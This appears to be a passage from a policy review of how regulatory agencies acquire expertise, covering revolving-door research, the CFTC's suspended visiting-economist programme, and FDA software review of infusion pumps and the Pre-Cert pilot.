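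Emery and Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, find a similar time limit in government contracting. They examined the careers of 420,153 people in top posts at 12,869 firms between 2000 and 2018. After a firm appointed someone who had left an agency within the previous two years, its chance of winning a contract from that agency in a given year was 74 to 87 percent higher than it had been three or more years before the move. Officials who had left government earlier brought no such advantage. An official's knowledge of an agency and contacts there seem to go out of date quickly, much as an engineer's knowledge of a firm does.

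Emery and Faccio think that firms hire these officials for their knowledge or connections rather than to repay favours. Firms were also more likely to win contracts in the year before an appointment, but the increase was no larger for the most powerful officials, who could have done the largest favours. The knowledge still cost the government money. Firms were more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts after the appointment, and when they did, the price increases were 24 percent larger. This happened mostly with simpler contracts, so project complexity cannot easily explain it.

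The timing was different at the Department of Agriculture. *Antecedents and Consequences of the Revolving Door* (Katic, 2015) examined approvals of genetically modified seeds between 1995 and 2010. Firms with revolving-door ties to an official got more favourable outcomes while the official was still at the department, but not after the official had moved to the firm. This looks more like influence over decisions from inside than expertise in dealing with the agency. A seed company may also gain less from a former official's contacts than a company negotiating over its accounts does.

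### How an industry insider could weaken the industry

*Going Into Government* (Hübert, Rezaee and Colner, 2021) uses a mathematical model to show how hiring people from industry can make an agency's policies less favorable to industry. In the model, every policy has a position, x, over which the government and an interest group disagree, and a quality, q, which both value. A government without expertise can write only a low-quality policy by itself, so the group offers a better one in return for a position closer to its own.

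The government gains bq from a policy of quality q, where b is the value of each unit of quality. It loses α(x − p)² if the policy is away from its preferred position, p, where α is how much it cares about position. Let V be the value to the government of the best policy it could write alone, after the cost of producing it. The government will accept the group's offer only if

bq − α(x − p)² ≥ V.

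Suppose b and α are both 1 and the group offers a policy of quality 9. If the government cannot produce any quality on its own, V is 0, and the group can move the policy 3 units in its own direction, because 9 − 3² = 0. If an engineer then leaves the industry for the government and helps it write a better policy, raising V to 5, the group can move the policy only 2 units with the same offer, because 9 − 2² = 5. The group must offer higher quality or accept less influence.

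Hübert and colleagues assume that the insider agrees with the industry and gets no money or career benefit from the move. The insider in their model still joins the government if doing so sufficiently improves the government's ability to make policy. The insider dislikes the resulting change in the policy's position but values its better quality.

The result depends on the insider being unable to change what the government wants. Hübert and colleagues make no claim about how often this is true. The assumption seems reasonable for an engineer who checks the halt threshold on a surgical robot for the FDA, but much less so for a former executive who runs the agency. The main version of the model also assumes that everybody wants higher quality. Everybody may want better drafting, but not everybody wants a safety requirement that adds a million dollars to a firm's costs.

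### Former auditors who check their old firms' work

Most accountants who review company filings for the SEC used to work for Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC, the Big Four firms that audit most public companies. A reviewer can therefore be assigned accounts that their old firm approved. Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024), in *Conflicted Regulators*, collected the work histories of more than 250 of these accountants and the outcomes of over 19,000 reviews. To find out who missed mistakes, they looked at accounts that companies later had to correct, since these were known to contain errors.

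SEC review teams with a member who had worked for a company's auditor were about 30 percent less likely to catch an error in the company's accounts. *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, a later summary from the university's McCombs School of Business, reports a larger gap. Teams without such a tie caught errors 32 percent of the time, while teams with one caught them only 16 to 19 percent of the time, depending on team size. Reviewers with ties asked fewer questions about the parts of the accounts that were wrong. When they did ask, the company was less likely to make a correction.

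The tie is indirect, since the SEC reviews the company, not its auditor. Toynbee, in *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, emphasises that the effect occurs even when the reviewer has no personal stake in or continuing relationship with either firm, and suspects that it is unconscious. A reviewer who spent years learning Deloitte's methods may find accounts prepared for a Deloitte audit reasonable because they look familiar.

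The effect is strongest in a reviewer's first three to five years at the SEC and then fades. It is also weaker for people who worked somewhere else between the audit firm and the SEC. The agency seems to know about the problem, but its precautions end early. A new reviewer's chance of being assigned a company that their old firm audited rises from 3 percent in the first year to 25 percent in the second.

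The study does not show that the SEC should stop hiring auditors. About three quarters of the reviewers had a Big Four background, so many of those without a tie to a given company must have come from the other big audit firms. The study therefore mainly compares former auditors who were checking their old firm's clients with former auditors who were checking someone else's. It does not show how either group would compare with accountants who had spent their whole careers in government. Toynbee thinks people from industry have an advantage in knowing where the risks are.

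Other evidence on people hired from industry is mixed. deHaan and colleagues knew the lawyer's earlier job in 195 of their lawyer-case pairs, and in 141 of these the lawyer had come to the SEC from a law firm. These lawyers were neither tougher nor more lenient on any of the three measures, although a sample this small could miss a moderate difference. They were also arguing cases in public after the SEC had decided to bring charges, which leaves less room for an unconscious habit of trust to affect their work than in a routine check of accounts.

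An older literature on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, is even less conclusive. Gormley found in 1979 that commissioners from the broadcasting industry were more likely to vote in its favor, but they may have voted that way because of their party. Later researchers disagree about what Cohen's 1986 follow-up found. Emery and Faccio report that it found a commissioner's industry background to be unimportant, while deHaan and colleagues cite it as support for Gormley.

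### Agency heads who move in both directions

An agency's head has far more control over its rules than a reviewer or a trial lawyer does. *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) traces the careers of people who led 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. The paper puts their number at roughly 500 in the introduction and 1,338 in the data description. About 69 percent had worked in the private sector before the top job, and 64 percent went there afterwards.

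They compared these careers with 126,796 federal rules and more than half a million enforcement cases. After adjusting for the year and for permanent differences between agencies, they found that agencies led by revolving-door regulators:

- produced 17 percent more rules, when they counted important rules more heavily;
- took 53 percent more enforcement actions, with total penalties nearly six times as high;
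- were 45 to 60 percent more likely to produce rules of above-average complexity.

The additional rules mostly increased regulation, which is hard to reconcile with a simple theory of leniency. Duchin and Wang conclude that the heads were either demonstrating competence or building bureaucratic capital.

The complexity results do not show whether the more complex rules are better or just needlessly complicated. Duchin and Wang measure complexity by counting a rule's words, its obligations such as "shall" and "must", and its logical terms such as "and", "or" and "if". A rule that set one limit for a surgical robot while it is cutting and another while it is idle would score as more complex than a rule with a single limit, but it might also be a better rule. An official who wanted to become a valuable consultant could raise the score by the same amount by adding pointless exceptions.

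*Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025), a summary of a later version of the study, defines a revolving-door regulator as someone who worked in the private sector for more than six months both before and after running an agency. Because the definition requires both, the results cannot separate the effect of private-sector experience from the effect of hoping for a private-sector job afterward. Presidents also choose who runs agencies, and a president who wants an active agency might pick an experienced executive to lead it. That agency would have been busier whoever led it. Agency heads also inherit cases from their predecessors, which makes the very large difference in penalties hard to interpret.

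### Which of these findings apply to rules?

| Study | Who moved | What the researchers measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| deHaan and colleagues | SEC lawyers leaving for law firms | Enforcement | Tougher if the next employer specialised in SEC cases |
| Tabakovic and Wollmann | Patent examiners leaving for law firms | Reviews of applications | More lenient towards future employers |
| Katic | Agriculture officials with ties to seed firms | Reviews of products | Better outcomes for tied firms while the official was in office |
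| Kubic and colleagues | Auditors joining the SEC | Reviews of company accounts | Fewer errors caught at the old firm's clients |
| Lucca and colleagues | Bank regulators, both directions | Job moves compared with enforcement | More moves when enforcement was intense |
| Duchin and Wang | Agency heads, both directions | Rules and enforcement | More of both, and more complex rules |

Duchin and Wang's study is the only one in the table that measures rules, and it measures their number and complexity, not whether they are right. Kalmenovitz, who joined the project later, also worked with Vij and Xiao on a 2022 study of rules, and its results point the other way. According to Duchin and Wang's summary, that study found that agencies whose officials have stronger revolving-door incentives, identified from salary patterns, issue rules that cost firms less to follow. These rules could be a favour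 to industry, or they could be the work of people who know how to achieve the same protection at lower cost.

It is uncertain how far the findings on cases and reviews apply to rulemaking. A patent examiner can help one law firm by granting one application, but a rule usually applies to a whole industry, including the competitors of any firm an official wants to please. More people also see a rule before it becomes final. But a favourable rule can be worth much more than a favourable decision in one case, and it lasts longer. The incentive to add complexity is probably also stronger in rulemaking, because trial lawyers and patent examiners mostly apply rules others wrote.

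Favouritism in rulemaking can happen. Toynbee cites a 2021 New York Times investigation of tax lawyers who left Big Four firms for the US Treasury, where they helped draft tax regulations that benefited their former firms' clients. They later returned to the same firms with promotions and higher pay.

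## What do detailees, visiting scholars and contractors add?

An agency that wants fresh knowledge can borrow a specialist for a year or two, ask a committee for advice or pay a contractor instead of hiring someone permanently. These arrangements can bring in people who would never make a career in government. They can also end abruptly, as one did at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), where visiting economists studied high-speed trading until an exchange complained. Researchers know a fair amount about why agencies use temporary experts but very little about whether those experts improve the agencies' rules.

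### Ways to borrow an expert

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state and local governments and some non-profit organisations. An assignment can last up to two years and be extended for up to two more, and the agency and the home employer negotiate who pays. The act does not cover loans from ordinary companies, so an agency can use it to borrow a professor who studies trading algorithms but not a programmer at a trading firm.

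Fellowship programmes hire people directly for a fixed term. In December 2025, the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's human resources agency, announced one called the US Tech Force, which places mostly young engineers in agencies for two years. About 500 had started by mid-November 2026, roughly half the initial goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). The Pentagon recruits through its own branch of the programme, according to Graham's *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent* (2026). Robles's *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (2026) describes plans for similar branches elsewhere.

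The partner companies at the launch included Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir. They agreed to consider Tech Force engineers for jobs afterwards, and can nominate their own employees to work temporarily in government. Federal criminal law bars all these engineers from working on a matter that would affect their own finances, or those of a company where they have arranged a job or are negotiating for one. The bar does not extend to a company that an engineer only hopes to join. Tabakovic and Wollmann found favouritism among patent examiners in much the same position. The risk of favouritism is probably smaller in the Tech Force because most of its work is on the government's own software, although several of the partners sell software to the government.

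Two years is a short time to learn how an agency works. A House bill would give technology fellows a faster route to permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*).

Advisory committees involve far more people. Doherty (2013), in *Seeking Experts or Agents of Control*, counts about 1,000 federal committees with roughly 70,000 members. Under a 1972 law, most committees need a new charter every two years, and agencies are free to ignore their advice. Doherty describes two ways a committee of scientists can improve an official's work. An official who faces an unfamiliar class of chemicals can ask the committee questions instead of reading the whole literature alone. The committee can also review the official's finished analysis in public, which gives the official more to lose from careless work.

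Doherty found strong support for the explanation that agency heads create committees mainly to get expertise, rather than to keep watch on civil servants whose politics they distrust. The study covered committees that agency heads created or renewed between 2001 and 2011. It measured when agency heads ask for advice, but did not track whether the advice affected rules.

### What the CFTC's visitors found

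The CFTC regulates markets in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. It had supported economic research almost continuously since 1976, according to its inspector general's *Semiannual Report of the Office of the Inspector General* (2014). Its economists published more than 100 papers under their own names, with a note that the views were not the agency's. The data mainly attracted outside academics, because the CFTC could trace individual trades to the trader who made them, while most other researchers had to use samples supplied by an exchange.

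Andrei Kirilenko joined the CFTC in 2008 and became its chief economist in 2010, according to WatersTechnology's *Kirilenko to Depart CFTC*. In *Testimony of Andrei Kirilenko* (2014), he told a Senate committee why a regulator now needed such data. On the old trading floors, traders wore coloured jackets, used standard gestures and stood in known places, so a trained observer could see who was doing what. In an electronic market, the observer has only the messages that computers send to the exchange.

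On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and rebounded within about 36 minutes, an event known as the Flash Crash. Kirilenko and his colleagues began to analyse trading records within hours. They concentrated on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of US shares. They concluded that high-frequency traders, firms whose algorithms trade in tiny fractions of a second, had not caused the crash but had added to the volatility. Their explanation of how such traders can contribute to a crash has four steps:

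1. When only a few contracts remain on offer at the best price, the fast traders take them and immediately post new offers at the next price.
2. Slower traders lose a little each time. They include market makers, who earn their living by standing ready to buy and sell.
3. Market makers protect themselves by keeping smaller stocks of contracts.
4. When an unusually large sell order arrives, they cannot absorb it, and the price plunges.

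Kirilenko, Matthew Baron of Princeton and Jonathan Brogaard of the University of Washington then studied who makes money from this kind of trading. Over two years of E-mini trades, a handful of firms took a disproportionate share of the profits. Newcomers earned much less and were more likely to give up. The leaders' share didn't shrink, although in a competitive market it should as rivals copy them. The economists also found that most of the high-frequency firms they identified were not registered with federal regulators.

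The first version of the paper put the average high-frequency trader's profit from the E-mini at $18,799 a day in August 2010, according to Pryor's *HFT research re-release prompts questions*. A later version estimated the cost to other investors at 0.22 basis points, or $2.20 on trades worth $100,000. A regulator would want both numbers, since together they suggest that the business is very profitable but that any one investor would hardly notice the cost.

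### A complaint from the exchange

CME Group, whose customers include high-frequency traders, owns the exchange where the E-mini trades. In December 2012 its lawyers complained in a letter to the CFTC that the agency had shared data with "non-Commission employees". Reuters later obtained the letter, and Themis Trading's *The Influence Of The For Profit Exchanges* (2013) quotes it. Themis, a brokerage and persistent critic of high-frequency trading, suspected that CME wanted to protect large customers from embarrassing research. The timing fits that suspicion, but nothing in the letter proves it.

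CME raised a legitimate concern. The law forbids the CFTC from disclosing traders' positions or trade secrets, and CME alleged that outsiders could work out trading strategies from the published research. Even aggregate figures can reveal secrets, since if a paper gives the combined profit of two firms, each can subtract its own and learn the other's. The Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee's *Restricting Access to Regulatory Data* (2013), a statement by a group of mostly academic economists and lawyers, proposed restricting only recent data, because old trades reveal little about current strategies.

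CFTC managers looked into the complaint for two days, then halted the research programme and barred the economists from publishing or presenting papers. In March 2013 the agency said that a management review had found problems with how the academics had come into the agency, their status, their access to its systems and the paperwork (statement reproduced from Bloomberg in Themis Trading's *Why Did The CFTC Suspend Their Visiting Academic Research Program?*, 2013). Kirilenko, who had left for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Reuters that he had worked hard to keep the data confidential.

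The CFTC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2016) estimates that the number of economists in the chief economist's office fell from 39 in December 2012 to 11 in January 2014. Both figures include contractors and consultants who visited to do research. The 72 percent drop is therefore a loss of people affiliated with the office, some of whom may have spent little time there.

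### The inspector general and the agency disagree

In January 2013, CFTC chairman Gary Gensler asked the agency's inspector general, its independent internal auditor, to investigate. The final report, in February 2014, concluded that the law allowed the CFTC to use confidential data for economic research. No witness knew of any misuse, and there was not enough evidence to show that anybody had broken the law. In 2015 the inspector general called the complaint an "unsubstantiated allegation", in a passage Zwirb quotes in *CFTC OIG Reports to Congress*.

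"Unsubstantiated" does not mean "false" here, because the CFTC had so few controls on who could use confidential data, or take it out of the building, that the inspector general could not rule out misuse. The same weakness probably existed throughout the agency, so it was no reason to single out the visitors. The paperwork also contained errors, but the inspector general considered them administrative and noted that managers had checked for them only in the economists' office.

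Managers strongly disagreed with the report's account of the facts and the law. According to Themis Trading's *Good Data Bad Data Part II* (2014), they also denied shutting the programme down and said the CFTC had been concentrating on swaps, a type of financial contract. A 2010 law had made the agency responsible for a swaps market of about $400 trillion, and it had issued more than 67 rules, orders and pieces of guidance in response, on a tight budget.

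But lack of time is a poor explanation for what happened to papers that were already written. The inspector general agreed that someone should check whether a reader could identify a trader from published totals, but objected to how long the checks took. Of 24 papers awaiting approval, the agency released three in October 2013 and four more shortly before the inspector general's final report. Some of the delayed papers contained no confidential totals. In September 2012, about three months before the complaint, the CFTC's lawyers had cleared the paper on high-frequency traders' profits. The agency cleared it again on February 19, 2014, two days before the final report.

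Delays like these matter more to visitors than to career staff, because an academic who spends a year on a paper and cannot publish it has little to show a future employer. The inspector general and the Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee both warned that restrictions on publishing would make it harder for regulators to attract good economists. An anonymous professor quoted by Themis said that similar research had also stalled at the SEC, and that some young academics had trouble finding jobs because they could not publish. This is one person's account, though a plausible one.

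The programme took years to recover. By January 2016 the agency was reviewing papers faster but had not fully restarted the visits. The chief economist had received $200,000 for outside academics in the 2015 financial year but spent it on other things, though he expected eight to arrive within months. The CFTC Office of the Inspector General (2017) reports that it began a third review but dropped it because of competing priorities. The visits eventually resumed. The CFTC's undated web page *Collaboration with Researchers* names twelve current academic partners and says that strict confidentiality rules apply. The agency now lists the paper on traders' profits among its own research.

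If the CFTC had kept clear records of who could see which data, and on what legal basis, it might have been able to answer CME's letter without stopping everyone's work on the programme.

### What the home employer learns

Experts on loan to an agency return to their employers knowing more about how it works. Kolympiris, Hoenen and Klein (2019) studied this in *Learning by Seconding* at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's academic research. The NSF borrows academics, known as rotators, to run its reviews of grant applications. After rotators returned to their universities, their colleagues raised more research money than comparable academics without a former rotator as a colleague. The rotators apparently passed on what they had learned about writing a good application.

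The NSF awards grants and does not regulate, but a similar transfer could happen at a regulator. An engineer on loan to the FDA from a university hospital would learn what reviewers look for in an application for a surgical robot, and could tell colleagues who design such robots. This might be harmless or even useful if it made applications more complete, but worse if the designers learned which weaknesses reviewers tend to overlook. Former SEC lawyers seem to take similar knowledge to their new clients, who were less likely to amend their filings.

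Mills and Selin (2017), in *Don't Sweat the Details!*, argue that detailees, officials on loan from executive agencies to congressional committees, supply expertise that the committees' small staffs lack. Detailees know how their home agency works, but they may hesitate to criticise it because they will soon return. A regulator that borrows staff from industry, as some AI safety institutes do from AI companies, has a stronger version of the same problem.

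### Contractors who work like staff

Dooling and Potter (2024), in *Regulatory Body Shops*, divide the contractors who help to write rules into three types. If the FDA were writing a rule on surgical robots, they might work like this:

- Ministerial contractors do administrative work, such as sorting thousands of public comments by topic.
- Expertise contractors supply a defined piece of science or engineering, such as a study of how often the robots' sensors fail.
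- "Regulatory body shops" place people inside the agency who function like its staff. They might decide which comments deserve an answer and rewrite the limit on the robot's movement.

Dooling and Potter think that ministerial and expertise contractors pose little risk, since officials can read a contractor's study of sensor failures and still make up their own minds. They worry more about embedded contractors, who can do almost everything "up to pushing the big red policymaking button", as one agency employee put it. These contractors' firms may have conflicts of interest that current law does not adequately address, and the agency's reasoning may suffer.

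Dooling and Potter also argue that embedded contractors could erode an agency's own expertise over time. Officials learn to write rules mainly by writing them. If a contractor's employees analyse the comments and draft the text, the official who signs off the work learns much less than they do. When the rule needs revision five years later, nobody at the agency may know why the first version took the form it did, so the agency hires the contractor again. Bellodi and colleagues found that agencies prefer to give a rule to someone who has worked on the same regulation before, and an agency that relies on embedded contractors will have fewer such people.

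The argument is plausible, but it describes a risk whose size is unknown. Agencies often turn to these contractors because they don't have enough staff to write the rule themselves, and without that help the rule may be late or never written. Dooling and Potter also warned that an agency that leaned on embedded contractors would have a weaker claim to *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abolished that doctrine for all agencies in June 2024, so this concern no longer applies. Their other legal concern, that the practice could violate the law on rulemaking procedure, still stands.

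### What stays at the agency

How much an agency keeps depends on what the expert produced and who worked beside them:

| Arrangement | What can stay | What is likely to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Detailee | Memos, and skills taught to colleagues | Technical judgement, and inside knowledge of the agency |
| Visiting scholar | Published papers, and data in usable form | The ability to repeat the analysis when the market changes |
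| Fixed-term fellow | Software and its documentation | Knowledge of why the software works as it does |
| Advisory committee | Written advice and minutes | Views on questions that nobody asked |
| Expertise contractor | A report on a defined question | The skill to update it |
| Embedded contractor | Draft rules and summaries of comments | Experience of having written the rule |

Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these arrangements leads to better-informed rules. One obstacle is that temporary experts rarely appear in the data. Bednar's capacity scores leave them out, and the officials whom agencies list as contacts for a rule did not necessarily supply its technical content. Kirilenko recommended in testimony that active automated traders should have to register and keep records, and the CFTC proposed a rule on trading algorithms the following year. His testimony may have influenced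 the proposal, but other people were calling for regulation too.

The economists' work is easier to trace in a different CFTC rule. In 2013 the agency proposed position limits (caps on the number of contracts a trader may hold) for 28 commodities to prevent excessive speculation. Staff economists later reviewed the studies that commenters had cited for and against the limits. In a draft that Conaway quoted in the Congressional Record, they judged the evidence inconclusive and called commenters on either side "simply incorrect" if they claimed that economists had settled the matter. More than two years after Kirilenko left the agency, they cited a 2012 working paper he had written with Cheng and Xiong as a sign that a common statistical test can miss the effects of speculation during a financial crisis.

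The economists sent the draft to the office of the CFTC's chairman, Timothy Massad, in June 2015. According to Conaway, a Republican who chaired the House Agriculture Committee, it never reached the full commission. Massad replied that it was an internal summary of studies from the public comments, that the 2013 proposal had already covered most of them, and that any final rule would summarise the comments in the usual way. *Massad denies silencing position limits analysis* reports that he also denied that the agency had censored its economists and attributed the decision on the draft to "priorities".

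The CFTC's chief economist was franker about a separate proposal for research on position limits. *House Ag chair asks CFTC to release staff economist report* (Powell, 2016) reports that he admitted first rejecting it as politically controversial. He added that his office did study other controversial subjects, including high-frequency trading, and that he did not think the CFTC had the data or in-house expertise for this one. That lack of resources is believable in an office that had lost most of its visiting economists, but it does not explain why a review of existing studies, already in its twentieth draft, stopped at the chairman's office. Conaway published the draft in 2016, shortly before the public comment period closed.

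## What did software experts change at the FDA?

The CFTC lost most of its visiting economists within about a year of an exchange's complaint. The FDA kept software engineers on its own staff for longer, and they had a clearer effect on policy. They helped change the evidence the agency expects from makers of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and nutrients into a patient's body at a set rate. A later plan to judge software companies instead of each product failed, partly because the FDA lacked the legal power and partly because nobody had worked out how to judge them. The FDA has had more success in letting makers agree software changes with it in advance, an arrangement that Congress wrote into law in 2022.

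### Why software is hard to review

US law has divided medical devices into three classes since 1976. Class I devices need only general controls, such as basic manufacturing rules. Class II devices usually must also meet special controls for their type. Class III devices carry the most risk and need premarket approval, which requires the maker to show directly that the device is safe and effective.

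Most class II devices that need a review go through the 510(k) process, in which the maker compares the device with one already on sale. If a device of low or moderate risk has no equivalent, its maker can use the De Novo route. The FDA then creates a new category with its own special controls, and makers of later devices can compare them with the first device.

Comparing devices works best when a small difference in design has a small effect. Fu (2011) points out in *Trustworthy Medical Device Software* that a one-inch nail is still useful if it is a ten-thousandth of an inch too long. But with one wrong key press on an infusion pump, a user can enter minutes instead of hours, and the pump will deliver the drug at 60 times the intended rate. Testing also reveals less about software than about hardware. If a radiation machine gives correct doses of 20 and 40 centigrays, an engineer can't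 assume that it will give a correct dose of 32.

According to studies Fu cites, software failures caused 6 percent of device recalls between 1983 and 1997, and 11.3 percent between 1999 and 2005. More devices contained software in the later period, so the increase doesn't show that programmers had become more careless.

The FDA traditionally examined how a maker developed its software and how the finished device performed in tests. On a web page about its pump research, the FDA says that a maker's development process gives only "indirect insight" into software quality. Existing methods could also comprehensively test only the simplest systems, and a modern pump could contain more than 100,000 lines of code.

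### Engineers who read the pumps' code

From 2005 through 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps, and makers carried out 87 recalls, according to FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010). The reports included more than 500 deaths (FDAnews' *FDA Targets Infusion Pumps in First Classwide Action* (2010)). The FDA concluded that many of the problems came from poor design and engineering, though users made some of the mistakes and a report does not prove that the pump was at fault. Some pumps registered one key press as two, so a nurse could enter 20 millilitres and the pump would read it as 200. Fu describes another case in which a programming error shut down a pump, and the patient received too little of a drug and suffered brain death.

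That error was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data than fits in the memory reserved for it and may overwrite something else. Testers can miss such errors because they may appear only in unusual circumstances. The FDA's Laboratory of Software Engineering, part of its Center for Devices and Radiological Health, looked for them with static analysis, which searches code for errors without running it. In an FDA case study of one device, analysts found more than 100 defects underlying critical functions in 210 hours of work, according to Mobility Engineering's *Static Analysis*. The tools raise false alarms, so someone who understands the code has to check the warnings.

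The Gray Sheet's *CDRH Software Forensics Lab*, an article in a trade newsletter, reports that the device center spent substantial time and money investigating failures this way. The center hoped that manufacturers would eventually pay for the work themselves, before selling their devices.

The laboratory combined permanent staff with temporary experts, including academics who came through a scholar-in-residence programme that the FDA ran with the National Science Foundation. The laboratory and the University of Pennsylvania developed a generic infusion pump, a free reference design with a list of hazards and safety requirements that manufacturers could adapt. Paul Jones, an FDA engineer, co-authored the laboratory's papers on pump software from 2007 to 2014. The CFTC's programme had no comparable continuity after its visitors left.

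In April 2010 the FDA offered to analyse device makers' code before they applied for clearance, and published draft guidance that recommended a new kind of evidence, the safety case. Jeffrey Shuren, the director of its device center, called this the agency's first action across an entire class of devices.

### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument that a product is safe. It has three elements: a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. Weinstock and Goodenough (2009), in *Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices*, give the example of a pump that must sound an alarm between 10 and 15 minutes before its battery runs out:

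1. The maker tests the alarm and finds that it sounds at the right time.
2. The maker shows that the tests covered old and new batteries and different electrical loads, since either could change the result.
3. It adds an analysis of the formula that estimates how much battery life remains.
4. It then has to explain why 10 minutes is the right warning. A nurse must be able to hear the alarm and have time to plug in the pump, but may ignore an alarm that sounds too early.

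A conventional application could stop after the test results and never address the last point, the one that matters to the patient. The FDA also had a practical reason to want safety cases. In the podcast *Assurance Cases*, Weinstock and Miller explain that an FDA reviewer had about 90 days to judge more evidence than anyone could read in full. With a safety case, the reviewer could follow the argument and pick out the evidence it depended on.

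### How much did the laboratory shape the guidance?

The idea of a safety case came from outside the FDA. British regulators already required safety cases for military aircraft, railway signals and nuclear plants. Weinstock and Goodenough worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which began discussing the idea with the FDA in 2005 or 2006. But they thank four FDA employees for their help, including Jones and Raoul Jetley, another of the laboratory's authors. The agency had people who could see what the method was good for and help adapt it to pumps.

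The laboratory's influence is easier to see in the technical details. In the final guidance of December 2014, the FDA asks makers for a static analysis of all the software in a pump. The guidance's list of hazards also closely matches the generic pump project's list, which appears in *Assurance Cases for Medical Devices* (Weinstock, 2011). For example, both lists attribute overheating to "incorrect or loose interconnections between devices" and include insufficient cooling and a faulty heat sink. Weinstock's slides came out a year after the draft guidance, so the wording could have been copied in either direction. Either way, the FDA's engineers had helped to develop the generic pump.

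*Assurance Cases for Model-based Development of Medical Devices* (Ayoub, Kim and colleagues, 2012) reports that some makers used parts of the project directly when they prepared their 510(k) applications. The knowledge also reached pump reviewers. Richard Chapman, one of the four people Weinstock and Goodenough thank, was the contact for safety cases in the pump review branch by 2014.

Makers found the new method difficult. The Gray Sheet's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010) reports that their first attempts were not very successful. Weinstock compared a good argument to a path of stepping stones, and said in 2011 that the FDA was finding too few stones in applications. The agency used lessons from these cases to add practical advice to the final guidance. It also appeared to relax its demand for clinical studies, according to The Gray Sheet's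 *Final Guidance* (2014).

The guidance had less legal force than the FDA had intended. In 2010 the agency planned to turn the draft into a special-controls regulation within months, which would have required makers to follow the recommendations or do something equivalent. The final document came more than four years later and was still non-binding. The engineers had already worked out what to ask for, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain this. Makers still had a strong reason to comply, since they needed the agency to clear their pumps. Weinstock said that makers had started to use safety cases before the guidance was final because they could "see the writing on the wall".

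It is much harder to tell whether pumps became safer. The maker of Medfusion pumps recalled some of them over software problems in 2019 and 2020, according to the Star Tribune's *Yet another FDA Class 1 recall for Minnesota-made infusion syringe pumps*. But a pump can stay in use for many years, and a few recalls don't show how many faults the new reviews caught.

### Judging the company instead of the product

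In July 2017 the FDA launched the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot. It covered software that is a medical device in its own right, such as an app that diagnoses a heart condition. The FDA wanted to know whether it could rely on a company's record of developing good software and spend less time on each product. It chose nine companies: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. *Companies Reflect on First Steps in Digital Health Pre-Cert Program* (Mezher, 2018) reports that officials spent two days at each company and that the companies mostly praised the effort.

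*FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* (Lenz, 2022) describes the programme's four parts. The findings in the table come from FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022).

| Part | What the FDA hoped to do | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Excellence appraisal | Judge whether a company consistently develops safe software | It collected 250 possible measures, but the early appraisals had no fixed criteria and their results were too vague to support decisions |
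| Review determination | Decide which products from an approved company could skip review | It could not yet identify low-risk products for which an appraisal was enough |
| Streamlined review | Review the other products faster, using what the appraisal had shown | An appraisal could not replace clinical and cybersecurity reviews for all moderate-risk products |
| Real-world performance | Use data from products on the market to check that they stayed safe | Companies had detailed data on use and malfunctions, but the FDA could not require more of it than existing law did |

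FDA officials learned a good deal about modern software development from the pilot, including how companies test code automatically, release updates continuously and compare two versions of a product while people are using them.

They had trouble passing this knowledge on to colleagues. In one test, the FDA took applications it had already reviewed and replaced some of the software documents with a summary of the company's appraisal. Reviewers could work with either a bare statement that the company had passed or a full report. Anything in between raised more questions than it answered, especially for reviewers with no first-hand experience of the appraisals. A few pages could not explain why the appraisers had reached their judgement, so a reviewer had to either trust it or repeat much of their work.

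### What the law prevented

The FDA concluded that Pre-Cert was impractical under existing law. Some of the program's difficulties came from running a small experiment under device law. The agency limited the formal tests to De Novo applications, and it found few suitable products. A De Novo decision also creates special controls for every later device of the same type.

If the FDA had cleared a new kind of sleep monitor from Fitbit on condition that the company passed an appraisal and sent monthly data on crashes, a competitor selling an equivalent monitor would have had to meet the same conditions, even if it had never joined the pilot. The FDA therefore had too few products to test the idea properly and could not confine the results to the companies that had volunteered.

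The limit of nine companies came from the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more people or companies the same questions. The FDA could have sought that approval, but it would have taken time.

Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer for device companies, had warned the FDA for years about its lack of authority. In *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* (Al-Faruque, 2022), he says the agency wasted time and resources on a programme it should have known was unworkable. He also objected that start-ups would find it harder than established companies to pass an appraisal. His clients are mostly established companies, so self-interest does not easily explain that objection. If Thompson is right, the FDA had enough software expertise but listened too little to people who understood the statute.

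Still, new legal powers would not have solved the whole problem. The FDA ended the pilot without knowing which products could safely skip review or having a consistent way to compare companies. Its own pump engineers could have predicted some of this. They had turned to static analysis and safety cases because a good development process is only indirect evidence of a good product, and Pre-Cert relied heavily on such evidence. The pilot's measures went beyond written procedures to include defects, complaints and withdrawn updates, but the finding that reviewers still needed clinical and security evidence about individual products supports the engineers' view.

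### Agreeing changes in advance

Makers of AI devices often want to retrain their software on new data, so filing a new 510(k) for every significant change is especially awkward for them. The FDA responded with predetermined change control plans, which let makers agree on changes with the agency beforehand.

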